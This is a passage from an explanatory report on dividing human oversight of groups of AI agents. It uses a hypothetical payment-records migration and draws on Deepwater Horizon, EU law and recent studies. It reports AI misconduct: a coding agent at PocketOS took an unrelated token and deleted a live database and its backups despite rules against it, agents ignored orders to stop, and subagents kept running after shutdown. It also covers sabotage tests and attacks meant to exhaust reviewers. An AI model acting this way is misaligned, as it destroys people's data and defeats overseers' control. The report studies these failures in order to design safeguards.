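The tendency to compromise also helps protect the team against sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result barely changed. An organization that trained its agents to defer more readily would get more from a real expert, but a compromised agent posing as one could do more damage.

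### How a vote can overrule the member who is right

Patel and colleagues propose a different way to combine agents. Their system breaks a job into small tasks and runs each one five times, preferably on different models, then groups the answers by meaning. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, a model picks the best one from that group. Otherwise the system adds runs four at a time, up to a total of 13. Patel and colleagues present this as applying the principles of high-reliability organizations, and say it achieves deference to expertise because "consensus aggregates multiple 'expert' opinions".

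The principle is to let whoever knows most decide, whereas a vote gives everyone equal weight. Voting works well against random errors. If five agents each err 5% of the time, independently, at least three of them are wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But suppose five agents examine one of the payment batches. Four think the second half of each paired refund is a duplicate, and the fifth has read the file that explains why it isn't. The vote is four to one for deletion, which is well over 60%, so the system doesn't ask for more opinions. The model that makes the final choice reads only the majority's answers, so it never sees the objection.

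More votes would make this worse. If each agent has an 80% chance of misreading a paired refund, a majority of five will be wrong 94% of the time, and a majority of 13 more than 99% of the time. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share, or supply knowledge that none of them has. In the refund example, though, one agent does have the knowledge but is outvoted.

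Correlated errors also undermine the system's headline result of 3.4 errors per million tasks, the manufacturing standard the system is named after. Patel and colleagues calculated that figure with a formula that assumes independent errors. They report a correlation of 0.08 between model families, and at that level their formula for correlated errors gives up to about 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a big improvement on a single agent's 50,000.

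A split vote is more useful as a warning. The system's agents split three to two on how serious a reported security flaw was. More runs settled the matter, but the disagreement also prompted a person to review the case. A four-to-one vote to delete payment records should also prompt a review. The company can hold the deletion until someone has looked at the file, without believing the dissenting agent or even knowing whether it is an expert.

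### Why stopping and permitting need different rules

A company can give the authority to stop an action, such as a deletion, to many more people and agents than the authority to permit it, because wrongly stopping an action usually does much less harm than wrongly permitting it.

Suppose that pausing a batch costs $500 and deleting the only correct copy of its records costs $100,000. A pause is worthwhile whenever the chance that the deletion is harmful exceeds 500/100,000, or 0.5%. A slight suspicion is therefore enough reason to stop the work, but anyone permitting it should be at least 99.5% sure that it is safe. A poorly calibrated subagent may be useful for stopping work, but it would be dangerous to let it approve work.

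The number of people or agents who hold each power also matters. If any of 40 agents can stop a deletion, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one will stop a faulty deletion. Copies of one model would do worse, since they tend to miss the same faults. If any of the 40 can permit a deletion, one careless agent is enough to let a harmful one through. Even if each agent independently approves only 1% of harmful deletions, there is a 33% chance that at least one will approve a given harmful deletion.

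The rules for permission should also apply to redirecting the agents, because new instructions start new actions. A subagent that suspects a problem with refunds should be able to halt deletions, but if it could also tell the other 38 subagents how to treat refunds, it might spread a second mistake. The carriers limit a sailor's authority in the same way.

Xian and colleagues suggest using deference to expertise among coding agents by letting subagents disobey a head agent "through negotiation", especially when a task is unsafe or the subagents lack the right tools. Disobedience seems right in those cases, but negotiation is risky. The experts in Pappu and colleagues' experiment also negotiated, and teams did worse when the experts gave way. A stop should stay in force until a person, or a check that doesn't depend on the agents, lifts it. The software that carries out deletions has to enforce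 the stop, so that an orchestrator can't get around it by reassigning the batch.

### When stopping is expensive

All of this assumes that a mistaken stop does little harm, which isn't always true. An attacker might place a false fraud warning in a customer's record, where a subagent will read it and halt. Xian and colleagues warn that agents are considerably easier to manipulate than a language model on its own. Still, the delay from a wrongly stopped batch is less harmful than the loss of records when an attacker tricks a subagent into permitting a deletion. The company can limit the delay by limiting what each subagent can stop. For example, a subagent might be able to halt any deletion that involves refunds but not the service that takes customers' payments. An attacker could want that service shut down, so the decision to do so should stay with a person.

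False alarms are a more ordinary problem. If all 40 agents reviewed every deletion and each wrongly objected to 1% of the harmless ones, about a third of harmless deletions would be stopped. Dietterich describes how police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. It correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. He thought an organization could manage even that rate if people carefully checked every alarm, but he didn't think an officer alerted by a body camera could do so while facing someone who might be armed.

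A company can therefore tolerate more false alarms when its work can wait longer. If all 39 subagents stop once during the night and each stop takes five minutes to review, the operator needs more than three hours to review them all. That may be acceptable if the batches can wait until morning. Grouping stops by cause also helps, since the database owner can resolve 39 objections to paired refunds with one answer.

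### Safe places to pause

Stopping agents can also leave work half-finished, such as a migration with some customers' records in each database. Saving the agents' progress isn't enough to solve this. The best answer is to design *safe pause states*, in which agents can wait without doing harm and from which people can resume or undo the work, much as a holding pattern lets aircraft wait safely.

Many tools for building agents save checkpoints while an agent works. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), one common kind of checkpoint stores the conversation, the agent's memory and the list of pending steps, but not the files the agent was editing or the programs it was running. When the agent resumes, it repeats every step it took after the checkpoint. If a subagent copied a batch of payments but was stopped before saving a checkpoint, it might copy the batch again.

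The latest checkpoint isn't always the right one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. Restoring the newest version would bring back the failed edit. An approval may also have expired by the time work resumes. If the database owner approved a deletion on Monday and customers received more refunds on Tuesday, the agent shouldn't rely on Monday's approval.

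Removing the agent's last few steps from its history doesn't undo their effects either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the files it wrote and the requests it sent remain. The computer running the model may also keep intermediate results from the abandoned attempt. In tests the paper cites, these results changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request to the model. This happens when the agent continues in a session that kept those results, so restarting in a new session is probably safer.

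The payment company could design its pause states so that each customer always has exactly one official record. This would let it keep taking payments throughout the migration, even when an agent is stopped. The old database remains the official record until a subagent has copied a batch and the copy has passed its checks. The new database then takes over, and the company keeps the old records for several days before deleting them. An agent told to stop finishes or reverses its current copy, starts nothing else and records where it stopped.

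The person who takes over also needs to understand what has happened. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a short, readable record of the remaining work, the values later steps will need and the evidence for the progress so far. The agent can resume from this record or hand the task to a person. A database owner who arrives at nine could use such a record much more easily than the full logs of 39 subagents.

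An agent that controls a pump or trades on a market may do more harm by stopping suddenly than by carrying on for another minute. Stopping such an agent has to trigger a fallback that someone prepared earlier, and fewer people and agents should be able to stop it.

### A right to stop that nobody used

Safe stops that cause little disruption don't help if nobody makes them. On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing 11 people and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. Transocean, which owned the rig, required every employee to stop work when necessary to prevent an incident. Bromwich (2011), who headed the American agency for offshore safety, told Congress in *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* that the crew had several reasons to use their authority to stop work that day, but that nobody did.

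The crew was preparing to leave the well and had to check that its cement seal would hold. They ran a test that imitates the lower pressure the well would face once the rig had gone. One pipe showed a pressure of 1,400 psi (pounds per square inch) and another showed none, which should have warned them that the seal might have failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) recounts that a respected senior drilling supervisor said this happened "all the time" and attributed it to a harmless effect. BP's day-shift leader on the rig accepted this, saying "if you have seen this so many times before, it must be true". The night-shift leader questioned the explanation, and others teased him for it. Then the crew watched the second pipe for 30 minutes, saw no flow and concluded that the seal was sound. (The testimony is thin and sometimes contradictory, because the people most involved either died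 or declined to testify.)

This was deference to an expert who was wrong. The supervisor met the first condition, since everyone knew about his experience, but his confidence was badly calibrated for this well. Someone with authority to stop work doesn't have to settle who is right. The night-shift leader could have halted the job simply because two gauges disagreed and nobody had tested the explanation.

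Joseph Keith, a technician monitoring the well for gas and unexpected flow, was uneasy about how much fluid the crew was moving around the rig because it made his readings harder to interpret. The Picayune Item's *Mud activities made tech uncomfortable on BP rig* (2010) reports that he told investigators he never considered using his authority to stop work, and that BP's leader and the engineers were better placed to judge. The Maritime Executive's *Halliburton Worker Says He Overlooked Signs of Well Blowout Risk* reports that he testified at a trial in 2013 that he had no authority or means to shut the well or stop the pumps. Both statements could be true if he was allowed to call for a halt but had no way to carry one out.

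Keith also lacked information. He worked for a contractor, in a separate room from the drillers, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody kept him informed about the fluid transfers. By his account, when he phoned to ask why the crew was starting the pumps in an unusual way, an assistant driller said they were "just doing it like that" and hung up. His day-shift colleague had raised concerns, but the transfers had continued. According to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* (2011), the joint federal investigation also found no evidence that the crew knew about all the anomalies of the previous two days, but still counted the failure to stop work as a contributing cause.

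Money was a further pressure. Bromwich said the project was more than $58 million over budget, and EHS Today reported that BP judged its drilling staff partly on cost, with no comparable measure for safety. Nobody has shown that cost pressure kept any particular person silent that night. More direct evidence comes from another platform in the Gulf, which exploded in 2012. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that contractors there kept working because they feared losing their jobs.

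The board also criticizes making it a duty to stop work. Workers may be criticized if they stop a job and blamed if they don't, so some will avoid learning about hazards. Britain and Norway give workers' safety representatives powers over dangerous work without a duty to use them, and Norway's representatives aren't liable for losses that a halt causes. The carriers impose a duty, apparently with good results, but they don't punish mistaken stops. How managers treat the last person who stopped work probably matters more than whether stopping is optional or required.

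Agents don't fear for their jobs, but they too can fail to use a right to stop. In Vaid's first experiment, nearly all the agents that had seen an accepted cheat ignored an instruction to stop and explain. Like Keith, a subagent may also have too little information to see the danger, or no command that actually halts a deletion. A company can also detect these failures by planting faults and counting how many agents and people stop them.

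It matters who can lift a stop, because lifting it allows work to resume. The American offshore rules that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed let someone chosen by management decide when to restart. The board worried that managers might resume dangerous work to save money, and preferred the Norwegian system, in which a government inspector decides after a safety representative has halted the job. In the payment migration, an executive who wants to finish by Friday shouldn't be able to lift a stop over refunds without the database owner's agreement.

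The rig's owner had given everyone aboard the authority to stop work. But the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that although the rig was sending its data to shore, apparently no one in authority there had to review the test results before work continued. A required review might have brought in someone who had not already accepted the supervisor's explanation. The payment company can let all 40 agents halt a deletion, but it should still require the database owner's consent to delete the old records permanently.

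## Who answers for what the agents do?

Suppose the database owner consents to deleting the old payment records after a quick look at the operator's summary. A month later, customers ask about refunds that no longer appear anywhere. Someone has to explain this to them and put it right, but it isn't obvious who, because each party has a fairly good excuse. The operator believed the summary they passed on, and the database owner relied on it. The executive set the Friday deadline but never saw the deletion. The company that sells the agents had advised its customers to check the agents' work.

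Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It can produce a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Agents widen the gap because they make choices that no person made or foresaw, and an agent can't apologize to a customer or repay them. Layered authority can widen it too, since each additional overseer controlled only a part of what happened.

### Blaming the nearest person

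*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian. Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, didn't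 work while Uber's software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

The driver may have been watching a television show, so some of the blame was probably fair. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for hours and taking over at the last moment, which people are known to do badly. The people who designed that job and switched off the braking were much less visible than she was in the video of the crash.

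Elish relies on a few accidents and on mostly American press coverage, so her cases can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The blame went mainly to the manufacturer. The machine had indicated to its technicians that it hadn't delivered the dose, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry. A crumple zone is more likely to form when an accident makes news immediately and an operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

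The payment operator is in that position. The approval log has their name beside 300 deletions but doesn't record the deadline or the decision to put one person on the night shift.

### Tracking and tracing

To say who *should* answer, we need an idea of what it means to control something that acts through many intermediaries. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one for autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, with two necessary conditions called tracking and tracing.

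A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how this can fail. It made no mistakes, but it relied on snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

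In the payment migration, the company wants every customer to keep their refunds. It tells the orchestrator to move the records without billing anyone twice, and the orchestrator tells subagent 17 to remove duplicates and compare totals. By then, the instructions no longer include the company's original reason. Subagent 17 would have acted the same way if the company had cared twice as much about refunds, because nothing in its instructions depended on that concern.

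The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should respond to. The 40 agents may respond well to the executive's wish to finish by Friday and not at all to the database owner's concern for accuracy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue a bad goal, so the condition can't settle whether the deadline or accuracy should take priority.

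*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A driver who is too drunk to drive safely at midnight is still responsible for having started to drink at eight. Similarly, if an exhausted operator approves a bad deletion at 2:10 a.m., the responsibility may trace back to whoever assigned one person to watch 39 subagents overnight.

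The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm. The same could easily happen at the payment company.

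| Person | Understands how the agents could lose refunds? | Expects to answer for lost refunds? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent software | Partly: knows that agents can mistake valid records for duplicates | No: assumes that customers check |
| Operator | No: trusts matching totals | Yes |
| Database owner | Partly: knows about paired refunds, but not how the agents compare records | No: assumes that the operator is checking |
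| Executive | No | Only for the cost and the deadline |

The gap in this example would be easy to close. The database owner could spend an hour with the operator learning how the subagents detect duplicates, and the company could tell the owner that they will have to answer for the result. The two philosophers have this sort of remedy in mind when they argue that designers have to plan training and institutions as well as machines. The gap gets harder to close as the system grows. The philosophers doubt that a military commander can properly assess everything about an autonomous weapon just because the official procedure requires it, and one person may be equally unable to understand a system of 40 agents that write one another's instructions.

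### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It divides these duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one in their work.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

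Article 26 covers the use of the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, though they include little about the overseer's motives.

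Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses or AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of sensitive uses. A system that only moves payment records is probably neither. If the company also had its agents use those records to judge customers' creditworthiness, that system would be high-risk.

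These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act to delay them. The Council of the EU gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists August 2028 as the last main milestone. So for now, a European company doesn't breach Article 26 by letting a tired operator approve everything, even if its agents screen job applicants.

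### When an orchestrator delegates

The EU AI Act contains no legal definition of an agent, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. It regulates AI systems, whatever their internal design, and an agent easily fits its definition of a system. But the Act was not written with orchestrators in mind. Earlier legal scholars, whose work the paper summarizes, found that it assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles, and that these assumptions hold less well when systems adapt and delegate.

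The definition doesn't make clear whether an orchestrator and 39 subagents are one system or 40. If they are one, a single oversight arrangement might cover them all. If they are several, each may have its own provider, particularly when the orchestrator calls on another supplier's agent during the run. Even with a simple agent, one company may provide the model, another the agent, and a third may use it, each with different duties. A company that builds its own agents on somebody else's model may be both provider and deployer.

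It is also unclear how much an agent may change before it has to be assessed again. The Act can require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Nannini and colleagues say is difficult to distinguish from ordinary adaptation in agents. An orchestrator that rewrites its subagents' instructions every night could make a substantial modification without anyone deciding to. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

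Their main advice to providers is to list every external action an agent can take, along with the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is sound, because the legal duties depend on those facts. A customer-service agent, for example, becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit decisions. But people use orchestrators partly because they can't list the subtasks in advance. A provider can still list the tools and data an orchestrator can reach, which sets an outer limit on what it might do.

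Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, since a company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act. In early 2026, the draft standard on human oversight was still confidential and had not gone out for public comment. The European standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues also report that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

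### Two proposals for setting limits in advance

Two proposals from 2026 would have people set the terms before the agents start. One comes from philosophy and the other from law.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late for harms that become visible only once they have added up. They want the *principal*, the person who delegates the work, to write a *normative agenda* beforehand that sets out the agent's rules, constraints and values, and when it must escalate. After the run, the principal inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, then revises the agenda.

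Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email, with dozens of messages an hour. A human secretary would gradually learn why a journalist should not hear about unpublished results, and the research leader could check that the secretary understood. Baum and colleagues think nobody can count on an agent to learn such purposes this way, so the principal has to write them down. In the terms of the earlier account, writing them down is a way to make the agent track a person's broader reasons as well as the immediate instruction.

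The principal's responsibility is then *strict moral answerability*. Even if the principal was not at fault, they owe the people affected an explanation of what the agent did, because the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This closes the responsibility gap without requiring anyone to prove negligence. It also exposes careful people to bad luck. If two principals write equally good agendas and only one principal's agent does harm, only that principal has to explain it. That seems acceptable as long as answering for a harm is kept separate from being punished for it.

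An agenda can fail in four places: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the payment migration, the company might never have written a rule about paired refunds, or the rule might have lost its meaning when someone turned it into instructions. The subagents might have received a clear rule and broken it, or a reviewer might have missed the violation in the logs. Different people would have to answer for each failure, so the list can help assign responsibility after an accident.

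The account is built around a single principal, but at least four people at the payment company have a claim to write part of the agenda. The executive wants speed, and the database owner wants every odd record checked. If the agenda is a compromise between them, the problem of many hands returns, because it is no longer clear which of them had the opportunity to take precautions.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone with the right to give it that permission did so. When agents from several organizations work together, a court may take years to answer these questions.

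The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each agent and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would also carry legal terms that software can evaluate when the agent acts, under the law then in force. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. Software could also block a subagent from deleting payment records that the law requires the company to keep, even if the orchestrator had told it to delete them.

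Existing law may need fewer additions when a company uses only its own agents. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The registry would be most useful when a company's agents deal with agents run by strangers. But it works only if those strangers' agents are included, and the paper lists agents outside the framework among its limits. It also lists among its open questions who would govern the registry, how attackers might defeat it and whether it works in practice.

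A legal person can also be a company. A customer could use registration to find out which company to sue over a lost refund, but the four people inside it could still blame one another. The philosophical account is better on what a person owes to those affected, while the legal one is better on enforcement and on work that crosses organizations. Neither would have prevented the loss of the refunds unless somebody who knew about them had written the rule.

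### Managers and their "AI employees"

The way companies describe their AI agents may be making it harder to settle who answers for what the agents do. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% worked for organizations that list AI agents on charts of their staff or workflow.

They then ran an experiment, with 813 managers in the final analysis. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers read that an AI tool had produced them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

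Across all the managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome, but it did have effects among managers whose organizations already put agents on their organization charts.

| Managers whose organizations list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Estimated change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for an additional review | 50% | +22 points |
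| Share of responsibility given to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share of responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

These managers checked the work less accurately, sent more of it to others for review, and felt less responsible for it. The human employee label did not have the same effects on accuracy or requests for review, so the managers weren't simply treating ALEX-3 as they would a junior colleague.

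The result is suggestive but may not hold up. If the 23% share held in the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 people, roughly 60 per label. The public part of the preregistration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention this subgroup, though the private full analysis plan may. Besides the label, the descriptions differed in how long managers had supposedly worked with the AI. They had recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which might be a reason to trust ALEX-3 more.

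The rise in requests for review was also partly a sensible response to the study's incentives. Wiles and colleagues paid managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalized unnecessary requests, so managers who did worse had more reason to ask. But escalation does little good if the next reviewer also assumes that the work belongs to ALEX-3.

Wiles said in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that every agent should have a human owner who is held responsible for what it does wrong. The experiment gives companies a reason to avoid job titles that suggest an agent is responsible for its own actions, but it didn't test whether naming an owner improves review.

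### Deciding and answering

A named owner doesn't have to make every decision. During the night, the operator may approve routine copies, a subagent may halt a deletion, and the database owner may take over when somebody finds an odd refund. But *answerability*, the duty to explain the result and put it right, has to stay with a named person. Otherwise, each time the power to decide moves, everyone has another reason to think that somebody else is now answerable. Fire services already work this way, with specialists making key decisions while the incident lead remains in charge.

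Naming someone as responsible on a form can also create a moral crumple zone. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish observes that this has stayed the same for decades while automation took over much of the control. If the payment company names the operator, it will have someone to blame, but the operator can't move the deadline or hire a second person for the night. The executive is the better choice, despite knowing the least about refunds, because they can do both and can also insist that the database owner read the instructions before the agents start.

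The others still answer for their own parts. A database owner who consents to a deletion without opening the records can't pass responsibility for that decision to the executive. If the executive goes on leave halfway through the migration, they must hand the role to someone who explicitly accepts it and has the same power to delay the work. If nobody accepts, the company should postpone the deletions until someone does.

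## Which ways of dividing oversight hold up?

When an executive is accountable for the payment migration, someone still has to approve copies at midnight and decide whether to stop for an odd refund. There are four main ways to divide this everyday authority.

- *Full approval*: one person approves every action before an agent takes it. If there is too much work for one person, others join and do the same job.
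- *Single director*: one person gives an orchestrator its goal and reads its reports. The orchestrator assigns the work, hands out access, checks the results and decides which problems to bring to the person.
- *Approval by stakes*: rules written in advance sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Agents take minor actions freely, and people approve the serious ones. An agent that delegates work passes on only the permissions the task needs.
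- *Specialist authority*: each specialist decides on one subject across all 40 agents, so the database owner rules on records and the security lead on logins. In an emergency, one incident lead directs everybody.

Six questions help to judge the four ways of dividing oversight. Does knowledge reach someone with authority in time? Can people handle the workload? Are the checks independent? Is someone responsible for each handover? Can anyone stop the work? Can authority shift when the situation changes? Nobody appears to have compared the four in a trial with a group of agents, so most answers are inferred from accidents, experiments on parts of the problem and arithmetic.

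### Approving everything

The main advantage of full approval is that nobody has to predict which actions will be dangerous. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that this advantage matters. Participants supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some decided on each action as it came up, some used an automatic setting, and some first wrote four rules about what the agent could do. In the first randomized sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, and 19 points less than those who used the automatic setting.

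This comes closest to testing full approval against approval by stakes, and full approval did better. But only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, they supervised one agent, and eighteen decisions are too few to tire anyone. The gap of about six points between deciding case by case and the automatic setting is too small to mean much with groups of 34 and 44. The safest conclusion is that people are bad at writing rules for an agent that is new to them.

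Scale is a much larger problem for the payment company. If each of its 40 agents takes 30 actions an hour and each approval takes 20 seconds, the agents need 1,200 approvals an hour. That is 24,000 seconds of work, enough to keep 6.7 people busy without a pause. In studies of missile operators, performance dropped when they were busy 70% of the time, and keeping each person below that level would take ten people. Over an eight-hour night they would handle 9,600 requests.

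Approval fatigue would be a serious risk at that rate, and attackers could cause it on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Hiring ten approvers also weakens each refusal. If one of them refuses subagent 17's deletion, another may get the same request from subagent 18 a minute later and approve it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends that tools let people distinguish denying one action from ruling out a whole approach. With several approvers, one person's decision to rule out an approach would have to bind all of them.

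Full approval is much more practical for a few agents than for 40. If each approval takes 20 seconds, one person overseeing four agents that each take 30 actions an hour spends 40 minutes of every hour on approvals. Full approval could suit the first hours of a new system, when nobody knows yet what it will get wrong.

### Directing one orchestrator

A single director has by far the lightest workload. If the orchestrator asks the operator a question every ten minutes and each takes three minutes to answer, the operator is busy 30% of the time, however many subagents there are. Changing course is also easy, because the operator gives new instructions only once.

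The drawback is that the operator knows only what the orchestrator reports. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in its details. In the payment migration, the plan to remove duplicates was sensible, but subagent 17 was wrong about what counted as a duplicate.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a way to supervise such a chain. The person at the top often can't watch every agent at the bottom, so each agent checks the agents it delegated to, signs a report on their work and passes it up. The operator would then monitor how well the orchestrator checks its subagents, ideally with an outside party certifying the orchestrator's methods. This puts a name on record for every handover, but a signature proves only who vouched for the work. If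 the orchestrator checks batches by comparing totals, it will sign for subagent 17's batch believing it to be correct.

A slightly wrong instruction can also pass down a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with an idea from management theory, the *zone of indifference*, which is the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority will carry out without thinking about them. Language models have a wide zone because they comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when an instruction is permitted but ambiguous. They also warn that a subagent may be reluctant to challenge the agent that gave it the task, much as a junior pilot may hesitate to correct a captain.

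Stopping the work also takes more than shutting down the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running, unseen, after someone shuts down the agent that started them. They recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every subagent below, and that subagents expire after a set time in case the shutdown doesn't reach them. Without these safeguards, an operator who closes the orchestrator's session may believe that the migration has stopped while 39 subagents are still working.

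Telling agents they are wrong may not be enough either. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file to hold it. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, although people kept telling them it didn't exist.

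Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or halt and ask a person for new authority. Accepting liability makes some sense when the agent belongs to a supplier that can pay for the damage. Within one company, only the halt is useful, because the orchestrator can't compensate anybody. A company that adds such halts before its most serious actions is already partway to approval by stakes.

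### Nine seconds at PocketOS

All these arrangements fail if an agent can get around them, as an accident at PocketOS showed on April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

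Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent came across mismatched login details and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a *token*, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete databases. With a single command, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

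The agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The agent later listed the rules it had broken. This is poor evidence of why it acted, but it does show that it had the rules. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He was at his computer at the time. He told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he realized something was wrong when he started getting texts because systems were going down.

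Crane and Railway disagree about part of the cause. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete access. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could create narrower tokens but admits that the process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists mostly limit where they work, for example to one project. A token that could manage domains in the live project might still have been able to delete that project's database, so the company also needed limits on which operations the token allowed.

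Railway's dashboard already had a better safeguard, which gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletion commands sent directly to Railway's systems took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands and to backups. It also recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported. In the meantime, Crane's customers worked from a three-month-old backup, and rental offices had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

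PocketOS had one agent and a founder who held all the authority, so we can't tell from the accident whether layered oversight works, but it is strong evidence about where to put the limits. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for a person to interrupt. An approval prompt might have helped, but the command identified the volume by a code, and someone approving it in 20 seconds could easily have missed what was being deleted. A token that worked only for domains would have stopped the deletion regardless of what the agent decided or who was watching.

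### Narrowing permissions at each handover

Tomašev et al. and Reid et al. recommend much the same design for groups of agents. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the part of its own access that the task requires, and software outside the agents should enforce this. A confused or compromised subagent can then do only limited damage.

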